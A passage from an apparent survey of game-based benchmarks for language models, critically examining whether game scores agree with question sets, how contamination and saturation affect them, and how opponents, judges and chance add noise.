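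Success on a fixed question set can also have other explanations. A model can answer a *WHODUNIT* question by remembering an Agatha Christie novel, and a long exam question tests reading as well as logic. But the evaluator can check every question before any model sees it, and relabel or remove those that test the wrong thing. In a game, the kind of reasoning required can change from one turn to the next. Early in Akinator, the guesser mostly has to think of possible objects. Near the end, it may have only three left and can deduce the right one from an answer that rules out the other two.

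## Do game scores agree with question-set scores?

We can also find out what a game measures by comparing its results with those of established tests. If Akinator tests deduction, models that do well on deductive questions should also do well at Akinator. Hu and colleagues compared their three games with Chatbot Arena and two question sets, LiveBench-Reasoning and GPQA. LiveBench-Reasoning contains logic puzzles and similar problems that its makers update every month, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

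### Five models and ten pairs

Their main measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. The rankings agree on a pair if both put the same model ahead.

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the Akinator replays, the order was Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama, Mistral. On LiveBench-Reasoning, it was Claude, GPT-4o, Llama, Gemini, Mistral. Of the ten pairs that five models make, the rankings agree on nine and disagree only on the order of Gemini and Llama, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

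| GameArena ranking | Order of the models | Tau with Chatbot Arena | Tau with each question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinator, wins | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Akinator, replays (deduction) | Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama, Mistral | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Taboo, wins | GPT-4o, Mistral, Llama, Claude, Gemini | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Taboo, replays (abduction) | Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama, Mistral | 0.6 | 0.8 |
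| Bluffing, wins | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bluffing, replays (induction) | Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two question sets share a column because they ranked the five models identically, so they amount to one comparison. (The values for Taboo wins don't follow from the printed orders, which give −0.2 with Chatbot Arena and 0 with the question sets.)

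Hu and colleagues describe the agreement with the question sets as particularly strong for the Akinator and Taboo replays, but five models can be ranked in only 120 ways. Compared with any given ranking, one of these has a tau of 1 and four have a tau of 0.8, so a random ranking would reach at least 0.8 about 4 percent of the time. The usual two-sided test also counts equally strong disagreement, which raises the figure to 8 percent. For a tau of 0.6, the two-sided figure is 23 percent. A tau of 0.8 therefore passes the usual 5 percent threshold only in a one-sided test, and only if we ignore how many comparisons the researchers made.

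The paper gives much smaller one-sided probabilities, 0.6 percent for a tau of 0.8 and 2.9 percent for 0.6, because its formula treats the ten pairs as independent coin tosses. The pairs are not independent, because a ranking that puts Claude ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-4o ahead of Llama must also put Claude ahead of Llama.

Hu and colleagues also report rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. For each depth d from 1 to 5, it takes the share of models that the top d places of both rankings have in common:

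RBO = (1 − p) Σ (share in common at depth d) × p^(d−1)

With p = 0.9, as in the paper, two identical rankings of five models score 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, the highest possible score. Yet the paper reports 0.98 for the Akinator replays and the question sets. This is probably because the measure was designed for lists of unlimited length, and software often adds a term for the part of the list beyond the ranked items, which here would be 0.9^5 = 0.59. With that term, the printed rankings give 0.97 for the replays, close to the reported 0.98, and exactly the reported 0.93 for Akinator wins. But the term can't explain the 0.61 reported for Taboo wins, because the lowest possible score would then be 0.74. Two exactly opposite rankings of five models would get that score, so a high score would be weak evidence of agreement.

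### One ranking for two kinds of reasoning

The Akinator and Taboo replays agree equally well with the outside benchmarks because, according to the paper, they rank the models in the same order. The Bluffing replays give the same order except that Gemini and GPT-4o swap places. These similar rankings cast some doubt on the claim that the games measure deduction, abduction and induction separately. LiveBench-Reasoning includes zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses elimination to work out who lives in which house, so a test of deduction should agree with it better than a test of abduction does.

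The identical order doesn't prove that the abilities are the same. People with long arms usually have long legs, and models that are good at deduction may usually be good at abduction. But if the two games always rank the models in the same order, comparing them can't provide evidence that they measure different things.

It is also unclear where the Taboo order came from. It puts GPT-4o second, but GPT-4o ranks no higher than third on any of the five replay scores the paper reports for Taboo. Ranking the models by when the secret word first appeared on their lists gives the order Claude, Llama, Mistral, GPT-4o, Gemini, which has a tau of only 0.4 with the question sets. Ranking them by the word's place on the final list gives a tau of 0.6.

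On these scores the two games may differ. The tau between Akinator and Taboo is 0.2 by first appearance and 0.8 by final rank. With only five models, that gap could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it may be unrelated to kinds of inference. Hu and colleagues suggest that Llama did relatively well at Taboo because it only has to respond to the player's messages, whereas in Akinator it has to think of questions.

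### Games, question sets and cognitive tests

Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared clembench games with two large question sets. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard mixes problems from linguistics, mathematics, common sense and other areas. The eight models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 7 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

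Momentè and colleagues first asked which tests best distinguish between models. Llama 3.3 70B did better than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on both kinds of test, but the ratio between their scores was larger in most of the games. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, which are about the same size, had nearly the same scores on the question sets but very different scores in the drawing game, two variants of Wordle and a game about keeping track of what another speaker knows. The researchers conclude that games distinguish between models better than question sets do, and that making a model larger doesn't guarantee better play.

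The ratio makes the games look somewhat better at separating models than they are. Scores of 2 and 8 have a ratio of 4, while scores of 70 and 85 have a ratio of 1.2, although the second gap is larger. Lucky guesses also raise a weak model's score on multiple-choice questions, which lowers the ratio. Scores in the drawing game were so low that the researchers left it out of their later analysis. Some of the separation is probably real, but a ratio between two very low scores can change a lot if one more episode succeeds.

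They then gave the models tests of individual abilities, many modelled on tests for people, and calculated how scores on each test correlated with scores on the games and the question sets. Tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both. Planning correlated more strongly with the question sets, while working memory, emotional intelligence and theory of mind (understanding what other people know and believe) correlated more strongly with the games. This makes intuitive sense, because a player has to remember earlier turns and anticipate how a partner will understand a clue.

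The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Working memory correlated significantly with the game about what another speaker knows (tau of 0.62) but not with MMLU (tau of 0.50). Eight models make 28 pairs, so the difference between those two values amounts to about two pairs being ordered differently. The paper's full table also has 77 correlations between ability tests and benchmarks, and about four would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance if none were real.

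The format of the tests could produce a similar pattern, because two tests can correlate when they require the same kind of response as well as when they require the same kind of thinking. The working-memory test takes place over several turns, like a game, and the emotional-intelligence test requires the model to write out ratings. The logic test is a newer version of the LogiQA set that contains the question about David. The researchers scored both it and BIG-Bench Hard by checking which answer option the model gave the highest probability, and the tau between the two tests was 0.86.

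The models also had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. That is a serious limitation now, given how much written reasoning helped Qwen3-8B guess cities. All eight models are old, and current ones may show a different pattern. Momentè and colleagues call their analysis of abilities speculative, because researchers still lack ability tests designed for language models.

### Video games and twenty benchmarks

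*lmgame-Bench* correlates models' rankings in its video games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks, but only for eight of its 13 models. The comparison covers five of the six games and leaves out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much.

Scores on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, correlated strongly with scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks. Tetris and the number game 2048 correlated with pattern-spotting puzzles, and Ace Attorney, a courtroom game with a lot of dialogue, correlated with a language benchmark. *lmgame-Bench* interprets this as evidence that each game draws on its own combination of abilities.

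The pattern is plausible, but a simpler difference, whether a model was built or set to reason before answering, could explain much of it. Even with the harness's help, three of the eight models solved no Sokoban levels. These three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, were also the only ones not built or set to reason first. Any benchmark on which reasoning models do better will therefore correlate with Sokoban scores, even if the two tests have nothing else in common.

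The paper also predicts each game's ranking from the models' ranks in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. This means fitting five weights and a constant to only eight models, so a good fit is easy to get. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.93 for Sokoban, but only 0.25 for 2048 and 0.30 for Super Mario Bros., so the weights for those two games are almost uninformative.

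### Watson & Holmes and other benchmarks

Leelawat and Griffin compared their detective cases with four benchmarks, using only the models that had scores on all of them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard expert questions, and ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are the coloured-grid puzzles.

| | Watson & Holmes | Humanity's Last Exam | Chatbot Arena | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.65 | | | |
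| Chatbot Arena | 0.70 | 0.55 | | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.51 | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The detective cases correlate moderately with all the other tests. This fits Leelawat and Griffin's view that their benchmark differs from the others, but not radically. Noise in the scores probably explains only a little of why the correlations are below 1, because Leelawat and Griffin estimate the uncertainty of a single run at 0.17, and the models they tested scored between 0.44 and 2.14.

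Surprisingly, the set of Victorian mysteries correlates best with a set of wordless grids. This is probably because newer models are better at nearly everything, so nearly any two benchmarks will correlate if the models cover a wide enough range. Another possible explanation is that both sets require the solver to find a hypothesis that fits a few clues, but this is less likely because Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, correlates even better with both sets of grids than the mysteries do.

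### Does practising a game raise question-set scores?

Training experiments provide stronger evidence than correlations because the researchers change the model. If practice at a game also improves a model's answers to questions it has never seen, the game and the questions must have something in common.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, on the adversarial version of Taboo. Each model first learned to follow the rules by imitating the winning side in games played by GPT-4. It then played against a copy of itself, with secret words from a list of 50,000 common words. Reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more likely and those that led to losses less likely. They did this three times, collecting new games from the improved model each time.

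Cheng and colleagues report that both models improved on a broad range of reasoning benchmarks and kept improving with further rounds of play. This suggests that practice at adversarial Taboo develops something useful for answering questions. Some of the improvement may come from the first stage, in which a weak model copied a much stronger one, but this copying can't explain the gains in later rounds. Those could come from better reasoning or from something more general, such as keeping to the point over a long exchange.

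Later results are mixed. *lmgame-Bench* trained Qwen2.5-7B on simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, BIRD asks for database queries, and WebShop simulates online shopping.

| Test | Before training (%) | After Sokoban (%) | After Tetris (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same board size as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
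| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, shown as a two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Practice at Sokoban more than tripled the score on Blocksworld when the blocks were shown as a layout, but made no difference when they were described in words. The model may mainly have learned to read layouts, which Sokoban also requires, since better planning in general should have raised both scores. The improvement in WebShop is harder to explain that way because shopping has no grid. The GSM8K score didn't change, though at 89.5 percent it had little room to improve, and the BIRD score fell.

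Slides for *lmgame-Bench* also report a check on whether the model had merely learned a format. Asking the model to write its thoughts between markers changed its scores considerably even before training, but on the two-dimensional version of Blocksworld, the trained models beat the original one with either format. Transfer also worked from question set to game, since practice on GSM8K improved the model's performance at Tetris.

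The same slides cast doubt on the gains reported for SPIRAL, another project that trains models by having them play against each other. Its starting scores on two mathematics benchmarks were much lower than those DeepSeek published for the same model. If the starting score is too low, any improvement after training looks larger than it is.

Other studies do find that training on games improves models' mathematics scores. *Play to Generalize* (2025) trained a vision-capable model on visual games and reports better results on mathematics and on questions from several academic subjects. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that rewarding only wins can't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that work in only one game, so it gives extra weight to games in which the model reasoned more abstractly. It reports substantial gains in general reasoning, coding and mathematics, especially competition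 mathematics.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *GlyphBench*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 game tasks and tested it on problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated puzzles. The trained model solved 63.48 percent, more than the original model or the versions trained on mathematics or on code. This is good evidence that what a model learns from games can carry over to single questions. However, some Reasoning Gym puzzles are themselves small games, so training on games may have helped more than it would on an ordinary exam.

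Game training seems able to raise question-set scores, but the result depends on the game, the training method and the questions. A higher score doesn't show which ability improved, because a model that learns to check its work will do better at deduction, abduction and induction.

### Why agreement doesn't settle validity

If a game ranked fifty models in the same order as LogiQA, an evaluator could use LogiQA alone, unless the game revealed something that the ranking didn't, such as where a player went wrong. The match wouldn't prove that either test measured deduction, because both might mostly reflect how large the models were or how well they followed instructions. In the study by Momentè and colleagues, scores on a test of instruction-following had a tau of between 0.62 and 0.76 with the five games in the full table, and of 0.64 with MMLU.

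Low agreement is just as ambiguous. It is what we would expect from a game that measures something new, and also from a game whose scores are mostly noise. In *lmgame-Bench*, 40 percent of the runs without the harness did no better than random play, and scores like that can't agree with anything except by accident. A standard formula from the theory of testing shows how much noise matters:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

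Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. Suppose a game and a question set measure almost the same ability, with a true correlation of 0.9. If the game's reliability is 0.5 and the question set's is 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.60. A second game with a true correlation of only 0.65 with the question set, but a reliability of 0.95, gives the same observed correlation, 0.65 × √(0.95 × 0.9) = 0.60. The first game adds almost nothing to the question set and the second adds a good deal, but we can't tell them apart from the observed correlation alone.

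The harness can also affect whether game scores agree with question-set scores. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Craftax, a game of exploration and survival, showing it the same world in three ways. The model earned 11.4 percent of the maximum reward when it saw a grid of symbols, 3.7 percent when it saw an image and 0.3 percent when it read the game's original text. A ranking of models based on the original text might agree poorly with a question set simply because the models can't interpret the display.

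A more useful check would start with predictions about which scores should agree and which shouldn't. Number guessing should agree better with LogiQA than with the stories about people like Carl, and situation puzzles should agree better with the stories. The check should use far more than five models, all similar in overall strength, so that the rankings don't merely separate large models from small ones. Hu and colleagues compared their games with general rankings instead of with separate tests of deduction, abduction and induction, so their comparison could not have shown that the three labels were right, however many models they used.

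## Are games harder to contaminate, and do they stay difficult longer?

A test that measures the right ability can still lose its value because models have either learned its answers or all become good enough to pass it. People who favour games expect both problems to take longer to arise with games than with question sets.

The argument that games are harder to memorize starts from the number of possible dialogues. If a guesser in twenty questions has ten sensible questions to choose from on every turn, and each gets a yes or a no, there are 20^20 possible games, or about 10^26. No training data could include more than a tiny fraction of them. The question about David, by contrast, has only one answer, which a model can repeat if it has seen it. New secrets are also easy to choose, so an evaluator who suspects that models have learned to guess the sextant can use a barometer next time.

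But a player can benefit from a leak without having seen the dialogue if it has learned which secrets are likely. The twenty-questions game in MT-InfoSeek has 111 common secrets. Seven questions that each halve the candidates can narrow 128 possibilities to one, so a guesser that had learned the list could in principle name any of these secrets on its eighth turn. GPT-5, the best guesser in that study, won only 54 percent of its games.

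### What leaks from a game

Anyone can download nearly everything in clembench, including the prompts, the word lists and the exact instances that make up the benchmark. Version 2.0 has 817 instances for its 14 text games. Schlangen and colleagues also publish the transcripts of all their runs, which totalled more than 3 gigabytes by 2025.

These files weaken the argument that games are harder to contaminate because so many dialogues are possible. The describer of "ugly" always starts from exactly the same text, and a model trained on the transcripts has seen clues that worked for this word. If it repeats one of them, its partner, often a copy of itself, may recognise the clue and answer "ugly" at once, so that the two replay an old game.

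A model trained on the transcripts also learns the harness's format. After seeing thousands of replies that begin with "GUESS:", it is less likely to omit the word and have its episode aborted. Its Played score and clemscore would then rise even if it guessed no better than before.

Publishing all this lets other researchers rerun the same games to check a score, and lets developers use the games for training, though such training doesn't always help, as with the Llama model in the city-guessing study. The public code also makes it fairly easy to look for contamination, because every game comes with a program for creating new instances. An evaluator could compare a model's scores on the published instances with its scores on new ones. The program for the drawing game builds new grids, and the one for Wordle draws on a longer list of words. New Taboo words take some manual work with WordNet,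 a database of word meanings.

GameArena's version of Akinator has no list of objects to leak, since players choose their own, but their choices are fairly predictable. If half of all players chose one of 32 favourites, a model that knew the favourites could find any of them with five questions that each halved the list, and still have fifteen turns left to look for other objects. This would raise the win rate without any improvement in deduction, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense, because the model has learned what people tend to choose instead of seeing test material.

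Published strategies can leak as well, but they help a player less than an answer key helps someone sitting an exam, because the player still has to carry out the advice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the effect of advice on models playing Earthborne Rangers, a long and fairly obscure card-based board game with up to 21 objectives to complete. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that three models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives when they had a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of, but remained well below the 20 that the player had completed. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

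### Swapping the names in detective stories

Researchers can check a question set for contamination by changing the questions and seeing whether scores fall. Gupta (2025) did this in *WHODUNIT* with about 80 public-domain mysteries by Arthur Conan Doyle, Agatha Christie and others. Gupta expected the models to know the culprits already, from the stories themselves or from notes and blog posts about them. One altered version of each story swapped all the characters' names, and others replaced them with names from Harry Potter, Hollywood or Bollywood.

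GPT-4-turbo identified 83.5 percent of the culprits, GPT-4o 82.7 percent and GPT-4o-mini 74.1 percent. Gupta calls the drop from swapping the names noticeable. Leelawat and Griffin put it at 1 to 3 percent, or one or two culprits in 80 stories.

It would be easy to conclude that the models were mostly reasoning, but a model can remember a plot without relying on the names. One of the stories is "Silver Blaze", about a racehorse that disappears from Dartmoor. A model that recognises the story can recall that the horse's trainer was to blame, then check what the trainer is called in this version. (The answer key names the trainer, John Straker, although Holmes announces that the real murderer is the horse.)

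The models may not have needed memory or deduction. Gupta prints extracts from two of the stories, and both include the scene in which Holmes reveals the solution. If the text given to the models included those scenes, they could have copied the culprit's name, whatever the names were.

A small drop can also conceal a good deal of memorisation. Let m be the share of stories for which a model normally relies on a remembered name, and q the chance that it would find the culprit anyway once that name no longer works. Then

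drop = m × (1 − q)

A drop of 2 points means the model relied on remembered names for 10 percent of the stories if q is 0.8, or for 40 percent if q is 0.95 because the solution is in the text.

The drop might instead have nothing to do with memory. Swapping names throughout a novel can make the text confusing, even to a reader who has never seen the story. The famous names make the results harder to interpret. In the results section, models do better with famous names than with swapped ones, but the abstract reports that widely recognised names lowered accuracy. If the results section is right, the swapped names may have been harder because the characters traded names with each other. A model that remembered James Windibank as the villain of "A Case of Identity" would accuse whichever character now had that name, but it couldn't make this mistake if every character had a film star's name.

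*WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a pilot study of a newer mystery test, raises the same concern about public-domain stories. It also criticizes *WHODUNIT* for not requiring models to identify the sentences that gave the culprit away. That requirement would catch a model that remembered only the culprit's name, but not one that had also been trained on a discussion of the clues, which is likely with Sherlock Holmes stories.

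### Comparing old and fresh material

A better test for contamination includes someone who can't have seen the old material. Suppose model A scores 70 on last year's questions and 58 on new ones. The fall of 12 points may mean that A had seen last year's questions, or that the new ones are harder. An older model C, trained before anyone published either set, scores 50 and 45. If the new questions are 5 points harder for both models, the rest of A's fall is the effect of exposure:

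exposure effect = (A_old − A_new) − (C_old − C_new) = 12 − 5 = 7

*WHODUNIT* has no such comparison, since models have probably all trained on the stories. People who had never read them could have provided one.

Epoch AI has a rough equivalent for a game. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, presents SpireClimb, a benchmark based on a video game in which the player climbs a tower, fighting monsters with a deck of cards collected along the way. Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so models have had plenty of opportunity to read about it. The researchers therefore also tested them on its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these win rates at the hardest setting of each game:

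| Player | Slay the Spire | Slay the Spire 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimated) | 85% | about 95% |

Astra and people both did better at the sequel, which Astra knew less about, because its hardest setting is easier than the original's. Astra's win rate rose by 18 percentage points and people's by 10. Percentages near 100 have little room to rise, so odds are a fairer comparison. People's odds of winning rose by a factor of about 3.4 and Astra's by about 2.6, so prior knowledge may have helped Astra modestly on the original. Mantell and Stewart conclude that the scores on the original didn't come solely from prior knowledge. That seems right, although any person or model that knows the first game probably has an advantage in the second.

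### What the defences cost

Evaluators can protect both kinds of test in similar ways, but each method makes scores harder to compare.

| Defence | In question sets | In games | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private material | Unpublished questions | Unpublished levels or cases | Outsiders can't check the scores, and some models may go untested |
| Regular replacement | LiveBench's monthly updates | New secrets or word lists | Scores from different months come from different material |
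| Generated instances | Puzzles written by a program | New grids, numbers or worlds | Some sets will be harder than others |
| Changed names or rules | *WHODUNIT*'s swapped names | New names for roles, pieces or actions | The change may alter the difficulty |
| Live people | New requests from users, as on Chatbot Arena | Human opponents, as in GameArena | Models face different people |

Private test material doesn't stay entirely private when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the evaluator has to send the material there. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the terms of use would have let the developer retain the test material. This protected the test but left an important model without a score. The same risk applies to the Watson & Holmes cases, which come from a printed board game, each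 time somebody tests a model on them.

Replacing questions every month limits how long a leak can matter. But to compare a model from January with one from June, the evaluator has to run both on the same questions, and developers may have withdrawn the January model by then. Generating new instances for every test has the same drawback, so clembench fixes a set of instances for each version, and that set can leak.

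Generated games also provide unlimited practice. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a program that started with almost no knowledge of how Slay the Spire works, played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer, and then won 90 of 100 games at a very hard setting. The program isn't a language model, but it shows that a developer doesn't need leaked games to prepare for a test that a program can generate. Developers have some reason to care about this game, since Anthropic uses it to show how well its models use their own notes. There is no evidence that any developer has trained a language model on it in this way. If one did, the model's score would reflect skill at Slay the Spire much more than reasoning in general.

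Changing names or rules is most useful for famous games. *FALSIFYBENCH* disguised the 2, 4, 6 task this way, but the disguised version requires more vocabulary. *lmgame-Bench*, which uses popular video games, also takes steps to limit contamination. Renaming offers little protection if the model still recognises the game, as with the stolen racehorse.

Games against live opponents have no script to leak. But people learn, and players in September may know tricks that nobody had found in July. A model tested later would then face harder opponents and could score lower without being worse.

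A game sometimes needs changes even when nothing has leaked. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply because the model had learned to exploit one card, which let it avoid much of the planning that the benchmark was meant to test. This was legitimate play, since the best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI banned it in September 2026 and published new scores for four models. Scores for older models predate the ban, but Epoch AI is reasonably confident that the ban wouldn't have changed them, because several other leading models did about as well without the card. An earlier scoring change, from averaging the last playthroughs to counting the better of the last two, had already meant that some old scores couldn't be compared directly with new ones.

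### How quickly both kinds of test became easier

Protecting a test from contamination doesn't keep it difficult. The games in ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set are new and largely unpublished, yet ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on them in a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, compared with 62.7 percent in the standard one. Developers could have practised on the public games, but not memorised answers to the semi-private ones. The stories in *WHODUNIT*, by contrast, have almost certainly been in training data for years, yet in 2025 the three models still missed between a sixth and a quarter of the culprits.

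Language models' scores have risen quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult set of 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. In January 2025, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. Leelawat and Griffin put the top score at about 38 percent when they wrote. In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8 percent, or 64.7 percent with tools such as web search. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

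The scores come from somewhat different conditions, but tools can't explain most of the increase, since they added only 8 points for Mythos Preview. Scores started low partly because the exam's makers checked candidate questions against leading models of the time and chose ones that those models tended to get wrong.

Web search also allows contamination without training, because a model can look up the answers during the test. A page of notes also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how Anthropic guarded against this when it evaluated Mythos Preview. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model review the transcripts, and counted an answer as wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on such a site. A guesser in Akinator has less to gain from searching, since no website records what the player is thinking of.

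At 74.2 percent, the exam isn't saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, unless errors in the answer key mean the highest achievable score isn't much higher. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) described two older question sets, MMLU and GPQA, as largely saturated, and added that success on such sets didn't always carry over to interactive tasks.

That gap has since narrowed quickly, and games have not stayed difficult for longer. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, leading models went from struggling to win Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty, with Astra at 98 percent. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to Astra's results in about the same time. In Earthborne Rangers, the best models were far below an expert in July 2026 and above the median human player once Astra came out in September. Epoch AI originally found that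 models didn't improve with repeated play, but this has changed too. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

These figures suggest that interaction alone doesn't keep a test difficult. They don't prove that games saturate faster than question sets, because Humanity's Last Exam appeared more than a year before the games, when models were much weaker, and winning a game at a basic difficulty is different from answering expert questions.

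When a game becomes too easy, the evaluator can often raise the difficulty without replacing the test. At the hardest setting of Slay the Spire, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20 percent of games, Astra wins 17 percent and the other models win almost none. In number guessing, the evaluator could use six digits instead of four. Making a question set more difficult requires writing harder questions and finding experts to check them.

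### Ratings without a ceiling

A question set has a highest possible score, and so does a game such as Slay the Spire, where nobody can win more than every time. When models play against each other, a stronger model makes the game harder for the rest. Most such competitions turn results into Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

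Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A leads B by 200 points, A wins about 76 percent of their games. If a new model then beats A 76 percent of the time, its rating will be about 200 points above A's, and the formula doesn't limit how many times this can happen.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to both doesn't change its result. If every model in a competition improved by the same amount, all the ratings could stay the same. A Werewolf rating of 1,700 therefore shows how a player compares with the others, not whether it can recognise a lie. A model could have the highest rating only because the other players are very poor. Ratings from two separate competitions also can't be compared unless some players take part in both.

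Some games have a limit even when models play each other. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so better reasoning can't raise one's rating above the other's.

Fixed opponents make the ratings more meaningful. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, then scores the program by its win rate against a fixed group of opponents, including strong programs written by people. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score overall, but won only 7 percent of its games against the three best human-written programs. Ranking the models only against each other would not have shown this gap. Because the opponents stay the same, an evaluator can also tell whether next year's models are better. However, fixed opponents bring back a ceiling, since a program that wins every game can't score any higher until someone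 adds a stronger opponent.

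## How much of a game score is due to opponents, judges and luck?

In GameArena's version of Akinator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 55 percent of its games and GPT-4o won 49 percent. Before asking whether Claude was better at deduction, we should ask whether it was better at Akinator at all, since another batch of games might have put GPT-4o ahead. The 2,240 sessions that Hu and colleagues collected cover 15 pairs of model and game, or about 149 sessions per pair. For a win rate p from n independent games, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p near one half, this gives

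1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 149) = 0.08

Each win rate is therefore uncertain by about 8 points either way. The gap between two models is uncertain by about 11 points, because both rates can be off, so a gap of 6 could easily be luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 55 and 49 percent at the usual 5 percent level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.06² ≈ 1,080

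sessions per model, about seven times as many as GameArena had. (Large gaps need far fewer. Mistral's 2 percent was clearly worse than the rest.)

A set of 149 questions has the same margin of 8 points on a single score, but it is better at comparing two models, because both answer the same questions and an unusually hard batch lowers both scores. Suppose two models score 55 and 49 percent. Only the first is right on 13 percent of the questions, only the second on another 7 percent, and on the remaining 80 percent they are both right or both wrong. The number of questions needed is then

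n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 + 0.07 − 0.06²) / 0.06² ≈ 430

A game can get some of this benefit if every model faces the same secrets, as in clembench. The benefit is probably smaller, because two guessers' games soon diverge if they ask different first questions.

In GameArena the players chose the objects, so Hu and colleagues checked whether the choice affected the results. Graduate students put together two sets of 50 sessions for Akinator and two for Bluffing, each with varied secrets, and the results agreed well. But the check could have revealed only a very large inconsistency, because the margin of error is 14 points for 50 sessions, and 31 points for each model if the five models shared the 50.

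### Wrong answers from the answerer

An evaluator can correct mistakes in an answer key before the test, but the answerer in a game makes its mistakes during play. One wrong "no" can lead the guesser to rule out the secret. If each reply independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a game with 15 replies has about a 46 percent chance (0.95^15) of containing no mistake.

Huang and colleagues used models as answerers in their games of twenty questions and checked them in several ways.

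| Check | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same model answers a question three times | 91.9 to 95.6% |
| Two other models answer the same 545 questions | 93.4 and 94.1% |
| A person answers 300 questions without seeing the models' replies | 90.7 to 96.0% |
| Two stronger models review the 1,669 turns on which both give the same clear yes or no | 99.9% |

Most disagreements concerned borderline cases. For example, two of the three models said a T. rex is not a living thing, while the third model and the human annotator said it is. A guesser who hears "no" to that question will probably stop considering animals. The last check is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out questions like this one, on which the reviewing models disagreed or gave no definite answer. It does show that clear mistakes explain almost none of the losses, since the guesser lost 72 percent of the 111 audited games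 and only one game contained an identifiable error.

The answerer's mistakes matter for comparing models if a better answerer would change the scores. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AFFORDANCE20Q* with a game in which the guesser asks about a hidden object's physical properties to work out which of eight uses it has. Their answerer agreed with human labels on 98 percent of questions about material but only 85 percent of questions about size, presumably because people draw the line between large and small in different places. Replacing this answerer with GPT-5 changed the success rates of six guessers by at most 2.6 points, without changing their order.

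A judge's mistakes would do more harm if one guesser's way of asking questions caused more of them than another's. In a medical task, Huang and colleagues had a model decide whether a guesser's question matched a fact in the case. A manual audit found clear mismatches for 9 percent of the questions from Qwen3-30B Thinking and 5 percent of those from GPT-5. The audit covered only 200 replies, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is a good reason to report the error rate for each guesser separately.

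### Answerers with no secret

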